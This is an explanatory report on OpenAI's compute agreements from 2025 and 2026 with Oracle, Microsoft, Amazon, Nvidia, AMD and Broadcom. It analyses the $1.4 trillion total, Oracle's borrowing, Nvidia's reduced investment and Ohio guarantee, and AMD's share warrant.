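# OpenAI's 2025 compute deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon

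## What OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025, and how the total reached $1.4 trillion

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced agreements between July and November 2025 for computing capacity to train and run its AI models. Its partners were the cloud companies Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when the company's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. The obligations in these agreements vary widely. Some are contracts to rent data centres at a stated price, others are plans to install chips that don't state a price, and the one with Nvidia was at first only a statement of intent.

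### Compute and the gigawatt

An AI company needs processing capacity, or compute, to train a new model on large amounts of data and then to run it whenever someone uses it. Both kinds of work run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell. According to Nvidia, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and Altman described new infrastructure as "the fuel that we need to drive improvement". According to *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026), OpenAI calls its reasoning a flywheel, in which more compute leads to better models, better models lead to better products, and the revenue from those products pays for more compute. The difficulty is that OpenAI has to order capacity years before it earns the revenue that should pay for it.

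Data-centre builders measure capacity by the electrical power a site can draw, because power limits how many accelerators the site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, which Fortune (2025) compares to the demand of nearly a million homes. Until recently, the largest cloud companies' own data centres could draw at most a few hundred megawatts, so one gigawatt is several times the old maximum.

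OpenAI executives estimated in 2025 that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same figure in October 2026. The $50 billion covers the accelerators and everything around them, including the building, substations and cooling, so a chipmaker that supplies a gigawatt of accelerators receives only part of it.

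Altman has used a slightly different measure, "total cost of ownership", which normally includes running costs as well as construction. On 29 October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had committed to about 30 GW at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion (post reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*). That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close enough to $50 billion that the two measures are easy to confuse. He hoped to cut the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt over a five-year equipment life and to add a gigawatt every week, but said OpenAI was "not committed to this yet" (quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*).

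### From one cloud provider to several

Until January 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was its exclusive cloud provider. That month, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, meaning the right to supply that capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

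On the same day, 21 January, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The initial shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. Construction had begun in Texas, but the partners were still finalising their binding agreements.

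Adding Stargate's $500 billion to the deals that followed would count much of the same capacity twice. Oracle's contract with OpenAI, for example, is part of Stargate. Five further sites announced in September 2025 brought the programme to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of planned investment. By April 2026, Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026).

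Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on 28 October 2025, after nine months, as part of the restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI in turn contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argues that the exchange suited both companies because OpenAI wanted far more capacity than Microsoft would have wanted to carry on its balance sheet. The $250 billion is a firm number, but neither company has published a timetable for spending it.

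### What OpenAI signed and what it only planned

Large deals like these often begin with a letter of intent, a signed statement of what the parties plan to agree to. The letter usually does not bind them to complete the deal. They are bound once they sign a definitive agreement, the contract that sets the price, quantities, dates and remedies. They may sign it months after the letter, or never.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, a newsletter article from that autumn, reported that Nvidia had provided the first $10 billion. But on 2 December Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had still not signed a definitive agreement, and that Nvidia was warning shareholders there was "no assurance that any investment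 will be completed". Fortune's report is the better evidence because it is later and rests on Nvidia's own filing.

OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of capacity in July 2025 without giving a price. The Wall Street Journal first reported payments of $30 billion a year. It later reported a contract worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, as relayed in Hamid's *OpenAI signed a $300 billion, five-year cloud deal with Oracle*. OpenAI and Amazon did announce a price for their deal, $38 billion, and RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* gives the term as seven years.

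| Partner | Date (2025) | Size | Duration | What OpenAI receives | Binding when announced? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July | 4.5 GW | Five years from 2027 (press report) | Rented data-centre capacity | Yes, by press accounts of a signed contract | $300bn, reported only |
| Nvidia | 22 September | At least 10 GW | No end date; first capacity due in second half of 2026 | Nvidia systems, plus up to $100bn of investment | No: letter of intent | No price for the systems |
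| AMD | 6 October | 6 GW | Several years from second half of 2026 | AMD accelerators, plus a warrant (a conditional right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price) | Yes | No price announced |
| Broadcom | 13 October | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | Accelerators of OpenAI's own design, with Broadcom networking | Term sheet (an outline of terms that precedes a full contract) | No price announced |
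| Microsoft | 28 October | $250bn | No timetable published | Azure cloud services | Yes | Announced |
| Amazon | 3 November | $38bn | Seven years | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | Yes | Announced |

The $100 billion in the Nvidia row would go from Nvidia to OpenAI, so it isn't part of what OpenAI agreed to spend. OpenAI also had smaller contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, with CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators.

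### Testing the $1.4 trillion

Altman gave the total three times in ten days. In a livestream on 28 October, he spoke of 30 GW and $1.4 trillion (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, 2025), and he repeated both numbers on X the next day. On 6 November, he added the period, describing "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years"; Bort's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (2025) confirms the date. OpenAI has no public filing that breaks the total down by deal, so outsiders have to work out the breakdown themselves.

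The three cloud contracts are priced at $300 billion (Oracle), $250 billion (Microsoft) and $38 billion (Amazon), for a total of $588 billion. That leaves about $812 billion of the $1.4 trillion for everything else. The three chip deals cover 26 GW, which would cost $1.3 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Together, the two groups come to about $1.9 trillion, nearly $500 billion more than the $1.4 trillion.

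Part of the excess probably comes from counting the same equipment twice. When OpenAI rents capacity, the cloud company normally buys the accelerators and recovers their cost through the rent, so a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre could count towards both Nvidia's 10 GW and Oracle's $300 billion. There is direct evidence that the deals overlap. The capacity OpenAI rents from Amazon consists of "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025), and Nvidia was one of Stargate's technology partners from the start. The extent of the overlap is unclear. OpenAI wrote that the Nvidia plan "complements" its work with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, which could mean that the 10 GW is in addition to their capacity.

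Besides double counting, another possible explanation is that the $812 billion covers accelerators but not buildings and power equipment. Spread over 26 GW, it comes to about $31 billion per gigawatt, which would be a plausible price for accelerators alone.

The growth of the total is easier to follow in gigawatts. In late September 2025, Stargate stood at nearly 7 GW and the Nvidia plan at 10 GW. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 17 GW comes to $850 billion, the total Newsio (2025) gave at the time. After the AMD deal in early October, The Decoder counted more than 20 GW from Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave and, using the same price per gigawatt, put the cost at close to $1 trillion. The Broadcom deal then added 10 GW. The Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle deals add up to 30.5 GW, which fits Altman's figure of "about 30". *OpenAI's goal*, a summary of news coverage of his remarks, names those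 four partners as the ones the $1.4 trillion covers.

If this reconstruction is right, the $1.4 trillion was an estimate of what 30 GW would cost, not a sum of contract prices. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds would then count only as places to put some of the chips, or not at all. Altman has not confirmed the reconstruction, and the match could be a coincidence. But the reconstruction would explain why the contract prices do not add up to his figure, and why the figure did not change when OpenAI signed its $38 billion deal with Amazon between his second and third statements (though a sum that small could also be lost in rounding).

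### The figures OpenAI gave in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI began telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. That is less than half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, but 史 (2026) points out in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* that the $600 billion covered only compute through 2030, while the $1.4 trillion covered AI infrastructure generally from 2025 to 2033.

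The shorter period explains much of the difference. If the $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over eight years, five years of spending would come to $875 billion, but the spending is not even, since the Oracle contract only starts in 2027. The February figure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had dropped any particular deal. The capacity target did not shrink either. In April, OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At the end of that month, it said it had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029.

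The dollar forecasts then rose. Parekh gives an intermediate figure of $665 billion, and in July press reports put the forecast to 2030 at $750 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, calculated that this was 25 per cent higher than February's forecast. A company presentation from the same month forecast about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this line covers "computing power and infrastructure", so some of the increase may reflect a change of definition.

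Signed contracts total less than the highest of these forecasts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally from November 2026, counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI at face value, including the maximum amounts of capped contracts. Five contracts add up to exactly that sum, leaving nothing for the 26 GW from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Estimates from the investment firm Bernstein, reported in 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026), put Oracle at about $300 billion, Microsoft at $250 billion, Amazon at $138 billion after an enlargement in February 2026, and CoreWeave at up to $22.4 billion. The chip company Cerebras accounts for the remaining $20 billion, under a three-year agreement described in 新浪网's *全球算力告急！OpenAI豪掷1450亿疯狂囤算力* (2026).

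Suppliers' accounts provide only a loose check on the tally. Oracle's remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, reached $638 billion in 2026, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. That is large enough to include a $300 billion contract, but the figure covers all of Oracle's customers, so it cannot confirm the size of any one contract.

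The priced contracts from 2025 come to about $610 billion, or 44 per cent of Altman's total, excluding the $100 billion that OpenAI added at Amazon in 2026 and the $20 billion for Cerebras. Bernstein expects the deals OpenAI has disclosed to cost $614 billion by 2030 if every one runs to plan, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. It is unclear how firmly OpenAI is bound to pay, as AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts, which make up $688 billion of the $730 billion.

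## Renting capacity from Oracle and Amazon

Renting from Oracle and Amazon means OpenAI doesn't have to borrow for buildings and chips, but someone else has to pay for them before OpenAI's rent comes in. The Stack noted in December 2025 that the largest cloud companies had mostly used their own cash. But Oracle has had to borrow and sell shares, and much of the debate over its contract with OpenAI has been about whether it could raise enough money.

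### How a capacity contract works

Oracle usually starts by leasing the land, building and power supply from a developer, which has to finance the construction. Oracle's finance chief, Doug Kehring, told analysts that Oracle pays nothing on these leases until the developer hands over a finished data centre with its utilities, according to The Stack. The developer and its lenders therefore carry most of the cost and the risk of overruns during construction. Oracle's risk at this stage is delay, because it can't charge a customer until it has the building.

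Oracle then buys the accelerators, "very late in the data center production cycle", in Kehring's words. Equipment makes up the vast majority of Oracle's capital spending, so most of Oracle's own borrowing pays for it. Oracle can borrow less if the customer pays for the chips in advance or supplies them, though the customer then has to find the money. Oracle can also lease the chips from the chipmaker, which is a form of vendor financing (credit or capital from a supplier that helps a customer obtain its products). Oracle reported that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by the end of May 2026.

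Oracle starts paying its leases, and the customer starts paying Oracle, once Oracle hands over the capacity. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, showed investors an example in October 2025 (Magouyrk, 2025, *Financial Analyst Meeting*) in which a customer pays $10 billion a year for six years, or $60 billion in total. Oracle's costs are about $570 million at the start and then $6.4 billion a year, for a total of $39 billion, which leaves a gross margin of $21 billion, or 35 per cent.

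The example makes the business look steadier than it is. Its costs are level from year to year, probably because accountants spread the price of equipment over its working life, but a supplier that buys its own chips has to pay for them upfront. Gross margin also excludes interest, which matters a great deal to a company that borrows to buy the chips.

After the handover, Oracle's main risk is that OpenAI stops paying, because Oracle would still owe rent to the developer and interest to its bondholders. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025), thinks Oracle could put the capacity to other uses. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of Oracle's September 2026 results call, gives his view some support. Customers were using 97.9 per cent of Oracle's GPUs, and Oracle was renewing or reselling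 GPU capacity at prices 20 per cent above the previous contracts. But those prices reflect a shortage. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI had weakened, and Oracle would then have to find new customers in a much worse market.

### Oracle's $300 billion contract

On 22 July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of capacity in addition to their first campus, in Abilene, Texas. Together the two would exceed 5 GW and hold more than two million chips, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). When the Wall Street Journal reported the $300 billion price on 10 September, SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the agreement. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the size of the deal on 23 September, describing "a partnership that exceeds $300 billion" over the next five years, but the 2027 start date still comes only from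 press reports.

$300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt for 4.5 GW of capacity. Five years of rent would come to about $67 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI executives thought a gigawatt cost to build. The remaining $17 billion or so would have to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

These are averages, and payments will start lower and rise as Oracle opens more sites. If OpenAI can use less than 4.5 GW on average over the five years, it is paying more than $13 billion per gigawatt-year of available capacity.

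Even so, $60 billion is a useful measure of how much Oracle depends on one customer. Magouyrk's presentation forecast that Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue would reach $166 billion in fiscal 2030, which ends in May 2030. OpenAI's average annual payment would be 36 per cent of that. The presentation also forecast that this revenue would grow by 126 per cent in fiscal 2028, which CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* attributes to the start of the OpenAI contract.

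Investors first saw the contract reflected in Oracle's remaining performance obligations, which grow when a customer signs and shrink as Oracle delivers the service. In September 2025 Oracle reported that the total had risen by $317 billion in one quarter, to $455 billion. Safra Catz, Oracle's chief executive at the time, said the company had signed contracts with three customers, and SiliconANGLE identified OpenAI as one of them. If Oracle booked the contract's full $300 billion in that quarter, OpenAI accounted for nearly all of the increase and about two-thirds of the total.

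Oracle's shares rose 36 per cent in a day, their best day since 1992, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value* (Prior, 2026). SiliconANGLE gives 42 per cent, which was probably the high point during trading. Investors were valuing future revenue from OpenAI, which was then taking in about $10 billion a year, and Oracle had not yet built the data centres needed to earn it.

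The backlog has since become less dependent on OpenAI. Oracle announced another $65 billion of contracts in October 2025, none of them with OpenAI, and the backlog had reached $664 billion by the end of August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported. If OpenAI signed no more contracts with Oracle, its share had fallen to about 45 per cent. Oracle expects to turn roughly half of the backlog into revenue within three years, according to AlphaSense.

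### The new Stargate sites

OpenAI announced five sites on 23 September 2025. Oracle was to develop three, and the other two belonged to a separate partnership between OpenAI and SoftBank. OpenAI gave a total capacity for each group but not for individual sites.

| Site | Developer | Potential capacity | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Over 5.5 GW for the three Oracle sites plus a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene | All permits in place; handover of Nvidia racks due within weeks (Oracle, November 2026) |
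| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Part of the same 5.5 GW | Site selected (September 2025) |
| Wisconsin | Oracle with Vantage | Part of the same 5.5 GW | Location and partner named (October 2025) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | 1.5 GW for the two SoftBank sites within 18 months | Construction under way, opening planned for 2026 (September 2025) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | Part of the same 1.5 GW | Site selected (September 2025) |

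The capacities in the table are upper limits, and Stargate's plan evidently did not yet include all of that capacity. They add up to 7 GW, but the planned total of nearly 7 GW also included the existing Abilene campus and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave.

Abilene is the furthest along. Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks there in June 2025, and OpenAI was training and running models on them by September. A year later, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings. These provide 618 MW, or 75 per cent of the campus's capacity according to AlphaSense. That implies a total of about 824 MW, well below the 1.2 GW given in *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. The lower figure may count only power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads.

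In a statement dated 20 November 2026, Oracle called Abilene "nearly complete" and said OpenAI's Astra-6 model was trained there. It described Shackelford as its next gigawatt-scale campus and said the handover of racks with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips was on track for the coming weeks. The statement doesn't mention New Mexico or Wisconsin.

Abilene's progress is good evidence that Oracle can build and run a large campus for OpenAI, but the campus predates the 4.5 GW agreement, and most of the capacity behind the $300 billion has to come from newer sites. Oracle is building faster. It delivered 850 MW to all its AI customers in the quarter to August 2026, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. At its investor day in October, it said it would have more than 10 GW by the end of May 2028, including 7 GW still to be added, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026).

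### How Oracle raised the money

Oracle entered the contract more heavily indebted than its rivals. In September 2025 its debt was 427 per cent of its shareholders' equity, against 32 per cent at Microsoft, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by SiliconANGLE. By December it owed about $106 billion. That month it raised its planned capital spending for the year to May 2026 by $15 billion, to $50 billion, and its shares fell 10 per cent in premarket trading.

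Investors worried that OpenAI was relying on future fundraising to pay its bills, while Oracle had "already borrowed, already built, and already committed" to spending years ahead of its income (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still have to pay its own bills on time.

Oracle spent more than planned. Its capital expenditure for the year was $55.66 billion, up 162 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year and planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. It raised the first half of that by selling $20 billion of new shares on the open market between June and August 2026. The timing was poor because the shares touched about $115 in July, less than half their September 2025 peak, as investors grew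 more sceptical about how Oracle would pay for its data centres.

Customers also paid for some of the equipment in advance. In the quarter to August, Oracle took in $23 billion from operations and spent $28 billion on capital projects, leaving free cash flow at minus $5 billion. AlphaSense puts capital spending at $18 billion after deducting these prepayments, which implies that they totaled about $10 billion. Without them, the shortfall would have been closer to $15 billion.

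At its investor day on 28 October 2026, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt, excluding the refinancing of old debt. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when analysts had generally expected it to be negative. It also expected capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. The shares rose about 11 per cent that day, to roughly $144.

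Oracle raised the whole $20 billion within a week, but on expensive terms. It sold about 86 million shares at $116 each, nearly a fifth below the investor-day close. It also sold notes paying between 7 and 8.65 per cent interest, high rates for a company that lists keeping its investment-grade credit rating as a priority. Including earlier sales, Oracle had raised about $88 billion since June 2025.

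Oracle still sought to reassure people, posting on X on 20 November, one minute after the US stock market closed, that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". The post added that vendor financing was in place, that further talks with vendors were only "additional options", and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle didn't say which reports it meant. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3 per cent in after-hours trading.

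The claim is plausible given the money Oracle had just raised, but Oracle uses "fully funded" to mean only that it needs no more money from shareholders and lenders. Its plan still relies on customers and suppliers. For fiscal 2027 it expects capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion, of which it intends to pay no more than $70 billion itself in cash. Its free cash flow targets are also forecasts, and they assume that customers pay on schedule. OpenAI is probably the largest of those customers, so Oracle's funding for the contract depends in part on OpenAI keeping to it.

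### Amazon's contract and investment

Amazon's first contract with OpenAI is much smaller than Oracle's, at $38 billion over seven years, or about $5.4 billion a year. It covers the use of Nvidia GPUs in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI (2025) said it would start using AWS capacity immediately, whereas most of Oracle's sites had yet to be built.

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon gave the size of their deal in gigawatts. At Oracle's average price of $13 billion per gigawatt-year, $5.4 billion a year would rent about 0.4 GW. That estimate is probably too low, because Oracle's 850 MW held just over 300,000 GPUs. At that ratio, 0.4 GW would hold fewer than 150,000, short of the "hundreds of thousands" that OpenAI announced. Amazon may be charging less than Oracle, or the payments may grow over the term.

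The companies aimed to have all of this capacity running before the end of 2026, with room to expand in 2027 and later. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether Amazon would meet that target. Outsiders would also struggle to check this, because the announcement included no gigawatt figure or exact number of chips.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 February 2026 that the $100 billion it was adding to the contract would be spread over eight years and include about 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's in-house accelerator. OpenAI will use the current Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027.

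The new Amazon capacity appears to cost less than half as much per gigawatt-year as Oracle's does on average. The expansion averages $12.5 billion a year, or a little over $6 billion per gigawatt-year if all of it pays for Trainium. Amazon doesn't have to pay Nvidia's margin on its own chips, and OpenAI said the agreement "lowers the cost" of running its models. The true gap is probably smaller, because the 2 GW will arrive in stages and OpenAI will have less than that for part of the eight years.

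Part of the capacity will also serve Amazon's customers. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, and the two companies are developing a service that lets agents keep their context between tasks. OpenAI will run both on the Trainium capacity. If both sell well through AWS, the revenue will help OpenAI pay Amazon.

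In the same announcement, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, more than a third of the $138 billion that OpenAI has now committed to spend at AWS. Amazon was to invest the first $15 billion at the start, an amount equal to nearly three years of payments on the original contract. The other $35 billion was to follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", but the announcement didn't list the conditions. Amazon warned in its own version that actual results could differ on matters including the planned investments and the effect of the conditions.

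The investment adds to Amazon's risk. Under the 2025 contract, Amazon could lose rent if OpenAI got into trouble, but it could look for other customers for the chips. As a shareholder, it could also lose the money it had invested.

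## Chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

Five months before Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, Nvidia announced a larger planned investment of up to $100 billion. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, then offered OpenAI shares in AMD as a reward for buying its chips. Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI build its own chip, announced neither an investment nor a share offer. These terms largely determine what each supplier could lose if OpenAI buys less than it planned.

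### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

Under the 10 GW letter of intent, Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

Constellation Research's *Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI* puts Nvidia's investment at $10 billion per gigawatt. Since a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, OpenAI would have had to find the other $40 billion from revenue, loans or partners willing to own the equipment. If $30 billion of the $50 billion went to Nvidia for its systems (an illustrative figure, as the companies published no price), Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion and collect $30 billion. In effect, it would sell a third of the systems for $10 billion of OpenAI shares and the rest for $20 billion in cash, before the cost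 of making them.

Analysts gave higher estimates of Nvidia's sales, of up to $500 billion for the whole plan (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Sales of $500 billion would leave nothing for buildings and power, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

The timing of the payments protected Nvidia more than it helped OpenAI. If Nvidia paid only after a gigawatt was in place, it would owe nothing until OpenAI deployed one. OpenAI or its cloud partners would have had to finance the construction first, and could only put the $10 billion towards the next gigawatt.

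### How the plan shrank to $30 billion

In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that there was still no definitive agreement with OpenAI. She said OpenAI was buying Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, but "does want to go direct". Nvidia had told investors to expect about $500 billion of demand for Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems in 2025 and 2026, and Kress said this excluded the new OpenAI plan.

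Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that its investments might never be completed. This was weaker evidence of trouble than it might seem because, as Roytburg notes, the warning also covered planned investments of $10 billion in the AI company Anthropic and $5 billion in the chipmaker Intel. Nvidia also warned in the filing that it could be left with unsold stock if customers fail to secure electricity or financing, since it orders components more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel.

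On 30 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled because some people inside Nvidia had doubts. Its unnamed sources said Jensen Huang had privately stressed that the agreement was non-binding and had criticised OpenAI's approach to business as undisciplined. According to Wu and Lichtenberg's *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (2026), Huang said it was "nonsense" that he was unhappy with OpenAI. But on 1 February he told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time". Asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said, "it's up to OpenAI."

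Huang was right about the legal position, because Nvidia had said in September only that it "intends" to invest. His answer also supported the Journal's main point, that the plan was no longer going ahead as announced, but not the Journal's explanation for the change.

On 27 February, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia (*Scaling AI for everyone* (2026)). The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.6 per cent of the company once the full $110 billion was in. Nvidia had finalised the purchase by 4 March, according to CTV News' *Nvidia CEO hints at end of investments in OpenAI, Anthropic*. Huang said that day that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", citing OpenAI's plan to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

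In return, OpenAI agreed to use 3 GW of Vera Rubin capacity for inference (running finished models) and 2 GW for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises 110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*. The 5 GW total is half of the original 10 GW, and Nvidia's investment comes to $6 billion per gigawatt instead of $10 billion.

Nvidia also seems to have given up the protection of paying in stages. Tom's Hardware mentions no conditions on Nvidia's $30 billion, whereas most of Amazon's money in the same round is conditional. If there are none, Nvidia's investment does not depend on OpenAI deploying the 5 GW.

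Vera Rubin was in production by June 2026, with shipments to OpenAI due in the autumn, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). But on 20 November Oracle was weeks away from handing over its first Vera Rubin racks at Shackelford. The letter of intent had envisaged a gigawatt of them by the end of the year, which OpenAI was unlikely to have unless other cloud companies were further ahead.

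### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia took on a different and potentially larger risk for OpenAI by agreeing to provide credit support for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's SB Energy plans to own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site will have 8 GW of capacity for computing equipment and use only Nvidia's AI systems. Nvidia's credit support covers the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 GW, with an option on the other 3.75 GW (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

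*NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the arrangement grew out of talks in which OpenAI wanted financial backing to obtain infrastructure loans. Lenders to a 20-year project depend on the tenant paying rent for the full term. Because Nvidia backs the lease, they can rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's.

Nvidia's support is a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if a property turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia's maximum liability is $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes Nvidia as having agreed "to spend" up to that amount, which is misleading because a guarantor normally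 pays only if something goes wrong.

The cap on Nvidia's Ohio guarantee comes to almost $25 billion per gigawatt, about half the usual cost of a gigawatt, even though the guarantee doesn't cover the chips. It is this high partly because it includes power procurement and transmission as well as construction. The cap is 30 times the combined maximum of Nvidia's guarantees for the data-centre leases of other AI cloud companies, which was $3.5 billion according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*.

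The first 800 MW in Ohio should open by 2028. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, so by then it will probably be selling a newer generation than Vera Rubin. The campus is therefore probably separate from the 5 GW that OpenAI committed to in February. Together they would total 9.25 GW, close to the 10 GW in the letter of intent. Much of the planned chip capacity would then still be built, but over a longer period, and most of Nvidia's potential exposure would come from guaranteeing a lease instead of buying shares.

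### AMD's warrant

OpenAI's 6 GW agreement with AMD covers several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 series. AMD (2025) called it a "definitive agreement", and the contract is binding. However, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt.

It does so with a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The shares vest (OpenAI earns the right to them) in tranches, the first after AMD delivers the initial gigawatt and the last only after purchases reach 6 GW. Chips that approved third parties buy on OpenAI's behalf also count toward that total, so OpenAI can rent AMD capacity from a cloud company and still earn shares.

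For the warrant to vest in full, OpenAI must buy 6 GW of chips and AMD's share price must reach a series of rising targets, up to $600 for the final tranche. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise a vested tranche. The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, which gives OpenAI five years to complete the purchases and exercise the warrant.

Just before the deal, AMD had about 1.62 billion shares and a market value of about $267 billion, according to The Decoder's *AMD signs a long-term deal to supply OpenAI*, which works out to about $165 per share. By 3 November 2026, the shares had risen to about $484, the closing price given in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

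| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares | Value per gigawatt bought |
|---|---|---|
| About $165 (before the deal) | $26 billion | $4.4 billion |
| About $484 (3 November 2026) | $77 billion | $12.9 billion |
| $600 (final target) | $96 billion | $16 billion |

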